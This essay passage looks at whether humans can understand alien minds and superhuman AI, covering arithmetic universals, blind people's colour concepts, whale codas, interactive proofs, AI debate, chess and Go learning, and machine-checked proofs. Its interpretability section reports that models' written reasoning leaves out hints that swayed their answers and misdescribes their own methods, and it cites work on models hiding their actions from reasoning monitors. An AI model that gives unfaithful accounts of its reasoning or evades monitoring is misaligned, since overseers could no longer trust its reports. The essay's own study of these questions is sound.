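Smithsonian magazine's *Conversing With E.T* objects that nearly every life form on the Earth's surface has vision. Universe Today adds that eyes of various kinds have evolved separately about 40 times. This evidence makes sightless aliens less likely on sunny planets, though perhaps not in an ocean under ice, but it has no bearing on what sightless aliens could discover.

Wells-Jensen thinks the line drawings in our messages, like the man and woman on the plaque that two Pioneer spacecraft carried out of the solar system, might mean nothing to the Krikkits. They might also convert large sets of data into sounds that we couldn't interpret. She suggests sending instructions for printing solid objects, which both species could explore by touch.

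The example supports Rescher about the order of discoveries, but the Krikkits still find the same moon and stars, partly because Wells-Jensen gave them human minds. In Scientific American's *What Linguistics Can Tell Us about Talking to Aliens*, she imagines a species with three hands and a word, "squirk", for the direction that is neither left nor right. She thinks she could learn to use the word. But she doesn't know whether languages would only get harder to learn as bodies became stranger, or whether at some point a human brain would be unable to learn them.

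### Why aliens might have to discover arithmetic

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that humans and aliens would be able to talk to each other. He offers two arguments for this in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), but admits they are "very weak".

His argument from economy starts with the limits on every mind's time, space and materials. If a scene has 50 features that can each be present or absent, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possible scenes. A mind that treated each scene as an undivided whole would never see the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. A mind therefore has to divide the world into objects that stay roughly the same and look for the causes of changes in them. Because time is limited, it also needs goals, and ways of breaking a hard goal into easier ones.

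The argument from sparseness is that some ideas have no close alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the simplest possible Turing machines and watched what each one did. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky concluded that any mind that develops by trying simple processes first will come across counting early, and will find the same version of it as everyone else.

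He also described what goes wrong when someone tries to change arithmetic slightly. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and count 1, 2, 3, 5, 6. Then 2 + 2 has to be 5, but this new 5 behaves exactly as 4 used to, so we have only changed its name.

Suppose instead that 139 and 145 are the same number. Subtracting 139 from both gives

$$0 = 6, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 4 + 5 = 9 = 3 + 6 = 3.$$

Mathematicians use systems like this one, which works like a clock with six hours, but a shepherd who used it couldn't tell six sheep from none. As a child, Minsky also spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of two, and each attempt either broke the rules of arithmetic or lost the signs.

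The search through Turing machines covered only a tiny fraction of the possible machines. By one common way of counting, there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three. What counts as simple also depends on the parts one starts with. Turing machines read and write separate symbols, which makes counting easy for them. Other ideas might be simpler for a brain that worked with smoothly varying quantities.

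Narens (1997), in *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, argues that aliens are more likely to share our continuous concepts than our discrete ones, and that we should be wary of assuming they share our whole system of natural numbers. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, offer some evidence for this, since they seem to have no words for exact numbers. They can still match one row of objects to another, which is part of what counting requires, but they show that intelligent beings can manage for a long time without the rest. However, it is hard to see how a species could design radio transmitters without measuring and calculating.

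Minsky imagines a critic asking about aliens so far beyond us that we could not understand their concerns. He concedes that communication with them "may be infeasible", because his arguments may apply only to minds still concerned with survival and control of the physical world. Even then, he hopes we might understand how they keep track of time and space, since every mind has to manage limited amounts of both.

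### Could we recognise a language we couldn't translate?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that we could never have grounds for calling something a language if none of it could be translated into ours. Imagine a traveller who hears an islander say "plim" whenever it starts to rain. She guesses that it means rain, which requires her to assume that he has noticed the rain and is saying something true about it. If she assumed that most of his beliefs were false, "plim" could mean anything. So she can translate what he says only if the two of them already agree about a great deal. And if every attempt at translation fails, she has no reason to think that the noises are words.

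Archaeologists are confident that Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete, is writing. Their confidence comes partly from its resemblance to Linear B, a script they can read, and from tablets that look like lists of goods with numbers. They are already interpreting some of it, so Linear A may not be the counterexample it seems to be.

Nagel's objection in 1986 was more damaging. He imagined people who never developed beyond a mental age of nine. By Davidson's reasoning, they could conclude that ordinary adults had no ideas beyond theirs, and they would be wrong. Whether something is a language doesn't depend on whether a particular person can recognise it as one.

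Davidson's argument is also about complete failure of translation. It gives us good reason to expect that we would share some beliefs with anyone we could identify as a speaker, but we can't infer from it how many of their other beliefs we would understand.

### What do people blind from birth know about colour?

In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke believed that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow, but could think that "yellow" meant how the flowers feel.

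In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny tested what blind people know about how animals look. They asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also measured how briefly and consistently sighted people described each feature.

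| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting | How easily sighted people put it into words (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which is the easiest feature to describe. They should have done best on it if they mostly remembered what others told them. Kim and her co-authors conclude that blind people mainly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but can't infer that a polar bear is white from knowing that it is a bear.

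Blind participants also made fewer fine distinctions. For example, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people alike ranked elephants and rhinos above cows and bears in size, but only the sighted group thought a bear was bigger than a cow.

A later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), separated knowing facts about colour from understanding how colour works. In a summary reproduced in the blog post *theories of color among blind people* (2021), Kim explains that blind adults often disagreed about the usual colour of things such as strawberries and stop signs. But when the researchers described objects that nobody had met before, blind and sighted people made the same predictions about their colours. Both groups considered whether the object was natural or made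 by people, and whether its colour mattered to its function. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), people blind from birth understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why.

Blind people share even some of sighted people's odd associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who became blind early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

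Locke was therefore wrong about how much understanding can pass through language. But blind people learn about colour from sighted people, in a language full of colour words. Although their knowledge is good evidence that minds without the relevant sense can learn a concept from others, it gives little reason to think they would have invented the concept themselves.

The Krikkits, for example, would probably not invent our concept of yellow even after they discovered light. A computer screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light. The mixture looks the same to us as the pure yellow light of a sodium lamp, because both affect the three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in our eyes in nearly the same way. A Krikkit instrument would show two very different kinds of light, and the Krikkits might wonder why we gave them one name. Once we had described our eyes, though, they could calculate which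 mixtures we would call yellow.

### What can a machine learn about the senses from text?

Language models offer a more extreme test, since some learned from text without any senses. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on the same scales people had used. Some scales weren't directly about the senses, such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to by smell or sight, or through actions of the hands or torso.

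People also disagree with each other about such ratings, so the researchers judged the models against how similar one person's ratings were to another's. The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence that a model's ratings resembled a person's less than another person's did.

| Type of question | Comparisons | Model as close as another person |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 28 | 16 |
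| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Bodily movement | 20 | 2 |

All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which was trained on both images and text. Models trained on images were generally closer to people on visual questions. This suggests that images provide something missing from text, although the newer models probably differed from the older ones in other ways. All four models are now several generations old.

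The missing information may also have been in the text all along. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave a small model extra training on human ratings, then compared how the model and people arranged English words by their links to the senses and movement. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, even though the test was in English. When the model was trained only on questions about the senses, its ratings for movement also improved.

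These transfers suggest that the model already held some relevant knowledge and learned to use it. But when the researchers presented the training material as questions and answers instead of ratings, the model barely improved at rating, so part of what it learned may have been how people fill in a rating scale. Neither study could establish whether a model had anything like the experience of smelling a rose, which Nagel thought no outside description could supply.

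### Do different AI systems arrive at the same picture of the world?

An AI model represents each word or picture as a long list of numbers, and similar things usually get similar lists. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even when one model learns from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They argue that photographs and sentences both record the same world, so a good enough model of either has to capture that world's structure.

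One of their tests used about a thousand captioned pictures. A vision model was given the pictures, and a language model was given the captions. For each item, the researchers found the ten others that each model placed closest to it, and counted how many of the ten were the same. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision model, but the highest overlap was only about 16%.

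Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenged the evidence, arguing that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to the world. Each model has many layers, and researchers often report the score for the best-matching pair of layers. A model with 30 layers and another with 40 offer 1,200 pairs, so the best pair may score high by chance. One way to correct for this is to shuffle the captions so they no longer match the pictures, then see how high the best score still is.

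*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the correction largely removed the upward trend in measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but not the trend in shared neighbours. Larger models were increasingly similar in which items they placed close together, but not in the distances between them. Similarly, a London Underground map and a street map show the same stations next to one another, but at very different distances.

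Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can make the trend disappear when researchers apply it to the best of many layers, so they consider it an open question whether models agree on the whole arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some kind of convergence overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, so the agreement can't establish that the models have found a single underlying reality.

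A simpler reason for caution about alien minds is that people wrote the text and took the photographs used to train these models, and chose what was worth describing. Two models trained on this material could agree because both learned human habits of attention. A better test would compare an ordinary language model with a model trained only on data that people didn't select, such as years of continuous sonar recordings from a reef. If both grouped the same kinds of fish together, it would be harder to attribute the agreement to human habits of attention.

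### What have researchers found in the clicks of sperm whales?

Sperm whales hunt by sonar in the dark, often about a kilometre down, and exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. In 2024, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from whales near the Caribbean island of Dominica. They found 18 rhythms and five tempos. The whales also stretched or compressed a rhythm slightly, often matching another whale, and sometimes added an extra click. The researchers counted 143 frequently used combinations of these features and compared them to a phonetic alphabet.

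If all 143 kinds of coda were equally common, each coda could carry about seven bits of information, since 2⁷ is 128. That is an upper limit, and whales may convey much less. The researchers borrowed the terms "rubato" and "ornamentation" from music, which can combine rhythm, tempo and ornaments in endless ways without conveying facts about the world. The variety of codas therefore doesn't show that whales use them to convey such facts.

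In 2025, Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported that codas also fall into two types according to the pitches within their clicks, which they likened to the vowels "a" and "i". This finding, too, is about sounds, and researchers know less about how whales use codas. Groups of sperm whales have their own typical codas, which probably help whales recognise members of the same clan.

To learn what a call means, researchers have to connect it with what animals do. In 1980, Robert Seyfarth and two colleagues played recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys in Kenya when no predator was near. The monkeys tended to run into trees when they heard the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Nobody has shown anything as clear for whale codas. A whale may be responding to something that happened far below the boat, so researchers need to record its movements and companions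 along with its clicks.

Researchers trying to interpret whale codas face the same problem as Davidson's traveller, with the added difficulty that whales are out of sight for much of the day. Like us, whales look after their young, search for food and keep track of companions. Patient observation could reveal some of what codas mean if they are about those things, but there may be nothing to translate if they are more like music.

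### What if the machinery of the mind is different?

Instruments can often overcome a difference in senses. A bat's call at 50,000 vibrations a second is too high for us to hear, but playing a recording at a tenth of the speed lowers it to 5,000, which most people hear easily. A difference in substrate, the physical material and machinery a mind runs on, is harder to overcome because it can change what a mind has reason to say.

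An octopus's arms hold at least as many nerve cells as its brain and control much of their own movement. Universe Today reports that David Gire and Dominic Sivitilli, who study octopuses, speculate about technological aliens with little social life and perhaps no sense of self or other. They think useful facts about astronomy might be the most we could exchange with such beings.

Machines could differ from us more deeply. Suppose a machine makes a hundred copies of itself in the morning, each copy makes a promise, and the copies merge their memories in the evening. We assume that the person who makes a promise is the same person who keeps it. The machines would need other rules for deciding which of them owed what, and might find our idea of a single "I" as odd as the Krikkits would find yellow.

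Shared memory would change conversation. People tell each other things because each knows something the others don't. If a group of machines could all read the same memory, much of what humans say, from gossip to lectures, would serve no purpose among them, and neither would secrets or most lies. A machine that could copy a skill as a file would also have little use for step-by-step explanations of it, though people would need them to follow the machine's work.

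Alfred Kracher, a retired scientist who spoke at the same workshop as Wells-Jensen, expects the most intelligent minds in the galaxy to be machines that have evolved away from their makers. He said there would be "no chance of mutual understanding". The psychologist Peter Todd was more hopeful about biological aliens. On a planet like ours, they would have had to find food and avoid predators and poisons, and their brains might have reused the solutions for more abstract thought, as he believes ours did. This reasoning may not apply to machines, which needn't have faced those problems.

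But Kracher's conclusion doesn't follow just from minds being made of different things. We can understand copying and merging well enough to describe them, though no human mind has been copied or merged with another. Today's language models run on machinery very different from our brains, yet they use human concepts because they learned from human text. Machines that learned mainly from one another might drift away from those concepts, but they would still have limited time and materials, which Minsky thought was true of all minds.

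Speed may matter more to such machines than any missing concept. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would wait the equivalent of almost 17 hours for an answer that took a person a minute. It might understand us fully and still ask us only about things it couldn't find out faster by itself.

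## Can people understand what a much more capable mind tells them?

A beginner at chess knows how every piece moves and may still have no idea why a grandmaster moved a rook. A machine could share all our concepts and leave us just as lost. How much this would matter depends on what we wanted to do with its answers. There are four possibilities:

1. Use the answer, as a patient takes a pill.
2. Check it, by finding out whether it is right.
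3. Follow it, by understanding why it is right.
4. Find the next answer of the same kind without help.

In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole reportedly walked up to a blackboard at a meeting in New York and, without saying a word, showed that

$$193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287 = 2^{67} - 1.$$

Anyone in the room could check Cole's multiplication and use the result. But the multiplication didn't show them how he had found the two numbers. He explained his method in a paper, and only someone who had mastered it could factorise another large number.

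People can have some of these abilities without the others. Doctors could check that aspirin relieved pain by giving it to patients, but they used it for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Many students can follow every line of a proof they couldn't have written. In Derex's experiment, people found faster wheels without understanding what made them fast.

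### Why can checking be easier than finding?

Cole said his search had taken "three years of Sundays", but checking his answer takes one multiplication. Any factor of his number has to be one more than a multiple of 134, which rules out most candidates, but the smaller factor is still the 1,445,580th of those that remain. At ten minutes per division, trying them in order would take more than 27 years without a break, so Cole had to narrow the search further.

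Computer scientists suspect that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but unavoidably slow to find, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, people could confirm many answers they could never have found.

But some answers don't come with anything short to check. Suppose a machine is asked for the shortest route through 1,000 cities and produces one. Anyone can measure that route, but showing that it's the shortest means comparing it with every other possible route, and there are far too many to measure.

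### How can a checker test a claim without following it?

Computer scientists have found a way to test some claims of this kind. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 labeled points, with lines joining some of them. The networks count as the same if someone can relabel the points of one to get the other. Anyone who finds such a relabeling can prove the networks are the same by showing it. There is no equally simple way to prove they are different, because ruling out every relabeling one by one would mean checking more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ of them.

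In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how a checker with little computing power could test the second claim by questioning a much more capable prover:

1. The checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random.
2. The checker shuffles its labels at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which network it came from.
4. They repeat this with a new random choice and a new shuffle.

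If the networks really are different, a sufficiently capable prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

After 20 correct answers, the checker can be almost certain that the networks differ without learning how they differ. Vlerick's colour-blind man could test his wife in the same way. He could show her a red ball and a green ball, swap them or not behind his back, then show them again and ask whether he had swapped them. If she was always right, the balls must look different to her, though he still wouldn't know what red looks like.

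In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that this kind of questioning works for a very wide range of problems, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. His theorem is called IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of problems for which a checker with limited time can test an answer by questioning an untrusted prover of unlimited ability. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes working out who can force a win in many board games, on boards of any size, if the number of moves is limited.

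The main idea is to turn the claim into a sum and then test the prover's answers about that sum at random points. For example, if *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, the formula *x* + *y* + *xy* has four values, 0, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 5. Suppose a dishonest prover says they add up to 6.

1. The checker asks how the total depends on *x*. The true answer is 3*x* + 1, which gives 1 + 4 = 5. To support the lie, the prover has to send a different line, such as 2*x* + 2, which gives 2 + 4 = 6.
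2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, such as 10. The prover's line gives 22, but the true value is 31.
3. The prover now has to defend 22, which means lying again about how the formula depends on *y*.
4. The checker picks a random value for *y* and works out the formula for that one pair of numbers, which exposes the lie.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks at random from a million numbers, a false line has at most a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right value in each round. A similar formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ values to add up, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and one direct calculation. Over those rounds, a lying prover has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of escaping detection.

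Most claims that matter to people can't be tested this way, because they aren't exact statements about a calculation. Whether a drug is safe depends on facts about human bodies, and questioning can't replace a trial if neither side has those facts. The prover also needs almost unlimited computing power to answer the checker's questions in the hardest cases. A very capable machine might correctly judge that White is winning a chess game and still be unable to prove it this way.

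Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei suggested a looser version in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two language models that had the text. This is encouraging, but the judges could have understood the stories if they had read them, so the result may not carry over to arguments that are too hard for the judge.

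### What did grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

Researchers can use chess to measure whether people can learn from a stronger mind, by comparing players' moves before and after teaching. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, its internal states still contain many concepts that human players use.

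Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero chose with ones it rejected, and searched for patterns in its internal numbers that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, and kept it only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on examples of it and if it fit AlphaZero's games better than those of human grandmasters. Fewer than 2% of the candidates met both conditions.

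Each of four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
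| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour was useful, though it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. Four moves after the bishop first moved, White could safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

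A strong player can follow this plan after seeing it. The general concept behind it is harder to define, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what two of their puzzles for the same concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, so people may learn to find more of a machine's moves without being able to say what they have learned.

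The experiment was small, and performance got worse on two of the 13 concepts and stayed the same on three. It also had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may only have learned to expect strange-looking answers, though Schut and her co-authors think players this experienced already look for unusual moves. Even after studying, the best human players missed more than half the answers.

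### Did Go players learn from machines or copy them?

The evidence from Go covers far more people. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs became available over the next year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined how this affected human play, using 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The study used the program KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best available move.

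The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, and then it rose sharply. The average move improved by about 0.6 percentage points. The study covered the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, so by KataGo's estimates the gains would add up to about 18 percentage points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. The first new move in a game was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016, but only 0.1 points worse afterwards.

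Players had apparently learned something general enough to use in unfamiliar positions, since memorising the machine's moves can't fully explain their improvement. When the researchers left out the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. Moves after the 20th had also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better when their opponents departed from the machine's recommendations.

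Shin and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused the change. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence from an earlier study, in which Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Army life could have held them back in other ways, but the contrast makes it less likely that Go players everywhere were improving for some unrelated reason.

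The same review reports that the gains levelled off in less than two years and that younger players improved more. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined more than 118,000 games going back to 1600 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves. Human openings may already have been quite good, and most of the improvement may have come later in the game.

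A version of AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017, and AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Professionals now study with such programs every day, but they don't understand all of their moves. One leading player says of the AI, "It seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension," in a passage from MIT Technology Review that towforce quoted on a chess forum (*Article*, 2026).

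### Who understands the Jacobian counterexample?

Mathematics is a better test of understanding than games because a proof is supposed to show why something is true. The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 is an especially useful example because Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, described in detail what he understood about it.

Over a short stretch of a spiral ramp, a map shows exactly where a walker is. After a full turn, the walker is directly above where they started, so several points on the ramp share one point on the map. The Jacobian conjecture is that functions built only from addition and multiplication never send two points to the same point in this way if their Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere and not zero. The determinant measures how much a function stretches or squashes the space around each point.

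On 20 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a function that breaks this rule. It turns three numbers into three others:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the outputs. For the second input, for example, the last line gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Computing the determinant by hand takes longer, but a computer can do it almost at once.

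Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the function. Ramos and colleagues checked the function with the proof-checking program Isabelle, and others published checks in a similar program, Lean, on the day of the announcement. Several independent mathematicians also verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

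None of these checks explained why such a function exists. The day after the announcement, Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He wrote that the formula looked like "a massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must be zero, while three polynomials of this degree have only 360 adjustable coefficients.

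Mathematicians had already worked out a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote in simpler terms. It starts with a cubic polynomial such as (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3). There are three ways to split this into a linear factor and a quadratic one, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor. A function that takes a pair of factors and returns their product therefore gives the same output for three different inputs, so the output alone doesn't reveal the input.

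But someone who already knows the input approximately can work it out exactly from the output. Suppose we know the linear factor is close to *t* − 1, and the product is (*t* − 1.01)(*t* − 2.02)(*t* − 2.99). Then the linear factor must be *t* − 1.01, up to a choice of scale, which Tao fixes with an extra condition. This function therefore behaves like the map of the spiral ramp.

Describing a linear factor and a quadratic one takes five numbers, but the counterexample uses only three. Tao therefore imposes two conditions on the factors, which leaves a curved three-dimensional space inside the five-dimensional one. It is still surprising that polynomials alone can straighten this curved space into an ordinary flat one. Tao confirms it with a page of algebra but writes that he doesn't have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation".

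A day after the announcement, people could check the whole result and follow most of it, but one of the world's best mathematicians still didn't fully see why a crucial step worked, despite being able to verify it. The conjecture is still open for functions of two variables, and someone who completely understood the example might be able to say whether a similar trick would work there.

Smith wrote on Noahpinion that Tao "turned to AI to help him understand the solution". At the end of the What's new post, Tao describes a more modest use, saying he discussed various aspects of the problem with a chatbot and had it confirm several of his calculations. He could check what the chatbot told him, so he didn't have to take its word to understand another machine's solution.

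This is a reason to hope that people will be able to understand superhuman results, but the case was unusually easy because the whole discovery fits in three lines.

### What does a machine-checked proof establish?

Most AI-written proofs are much longer. On 1 August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from a then unreleased model. Each result resolved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript was 249 pages long and came with complete proofs in Lean. In October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

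To check a proof in Lean, someone has to write the theorem and every step of the argument in a precise formal language. Lean then tests whether each step follows from the ones before. Like the program that verified the four-colour theorem, it relies on a small core that people can inspect, so the length of the proof hardly affects whether they can trust the check. The author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but Quartz reported that the ten August proofs contained none.

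A reader still has to check that the formal theorem means what it seems to mean. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers, which can't be negative. Someone who overlooks these conventions could write a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem and is much easier to prove. The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so a person can study them closely.

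Without a formal version of a proof, experts have to read the argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Human proofs can also be hard to check. In 2012, the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki released a proof, about 500 pages long, of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Six years later, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix said it contained a serious gap. Mochizuki disagreed, and most specialists outside his circle have not accepted the proof.

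A Lean proof could settle a dispute like that, but it may not help anyone follow the argument. Formal proofs spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, and they rarely show which idea made the rest possible. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes one response, in which the company Axiom publishes a readable proof alongside each formal one. Readers can study the ideas in the readable proof and rely on the formal one for certainty.

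When people build on a result, it becomes clearer whether they understood it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about distances between points. OpenAI says the disproof has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. The company has an interest in saying so, but other mathematicians can read that work and judge it.

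Machine-checked proofs also don't show how often a model fails. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten August results but didn't say how many other problems it spent the same amount on without solving them. Without that number, it is harder to judge how capable the model is, though the ten theorems are no less true. In June, 16 researchers had published the Leiden Declaration, which Fortune (2026) describes as a call for rules on transparency, attribution and peer review in AI mathematics.

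### Can researchers read a machine's methods from the inside?

A proof shows why a theorem is true, but not how the machine thought of it. People who want to find the next theorem themselves may need to know that too. They could ask the machine, or examine its internal states using methods from a field called interpretability.

Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in 2023 with a small neural network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On such a clock, 100 + 20 is 7. The researchers expected to find some form of ordinary addition, but the network had turned each number into an angle and used formulas from trigonometry, including

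$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Adding two angles means turning around a circle, like the hand of a clock with 113 hours, so the total automatically wraps back to the start. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the parts of the signal that should matter if it was right, and the network began to fail. Removing other parts did not harm the network in this way. Readers of the paper can follow the network's method, check it and carry it out by hand.

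Large language models are much harder to explain. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues traced how one of Anthropic's models decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. They found that it represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a curve and compares this with the line's width. Explaining this one narrow skill took a long technical paper, and a model that proves theorems uses a great many skills at once.

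Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning is far easier to read than internal states, but it isn't always accurate. Another team at Anthropic studied how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total, while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 and carry the 1, because it had learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it.

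Models can also leave out what influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models may behave differently.

Written reasoning is probably more reliable when a problem is too hard to solve without it. Someone multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper usually has to write down the real intermediate results, because they can't hold them all in mind. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models were much worse at hiding what they were doing when a task forced them to reason in writing.

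People can check a machine's mathematical proof without relying on its account of its own thinking, so the accuracy of that account doesn't matter much. It matters far more for advice that nobody can check in advance. If a machine recommends an economic policy, people may want to know whether the recommendation is based on a prediction that the policy will work or merely on what the machine has learned they like to hear. The machine's written reasoning might not reveal this, and researchers might be able to tell from its internal states only if they know what to look for.

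### What happens when there is too much to understand?

Even if people can understand any single result, they may not have time to understand them all. At a week per manuscript, one expert would take almost 14 years to referee OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. A thousand experts could finish in a week, but few mathematicians are qualified to judge any particular manuscript, and they have other work to do.

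The problem gets worse if AI systems keep speeding up. Suppose they produce 100 important results in the first year and their output doubles every year after that, while people can understand 100 new results a year. After ten years there would be 102,300 results. People would understand about 1% of them, down from all of them after the first year, even though they would be learning at the same rate.

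People wouldn't need to follow everything to benefit. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about 100 mathematicians several decades and more than 10,000 pages. Very few people have ever understood the whole proof, but many use the theorem. As the experts aged, some started writing a shorter version so that the knowledge wouldn't die with them. AI could help by finding simpler proofs and answering readers' questions, as it did for Tao.

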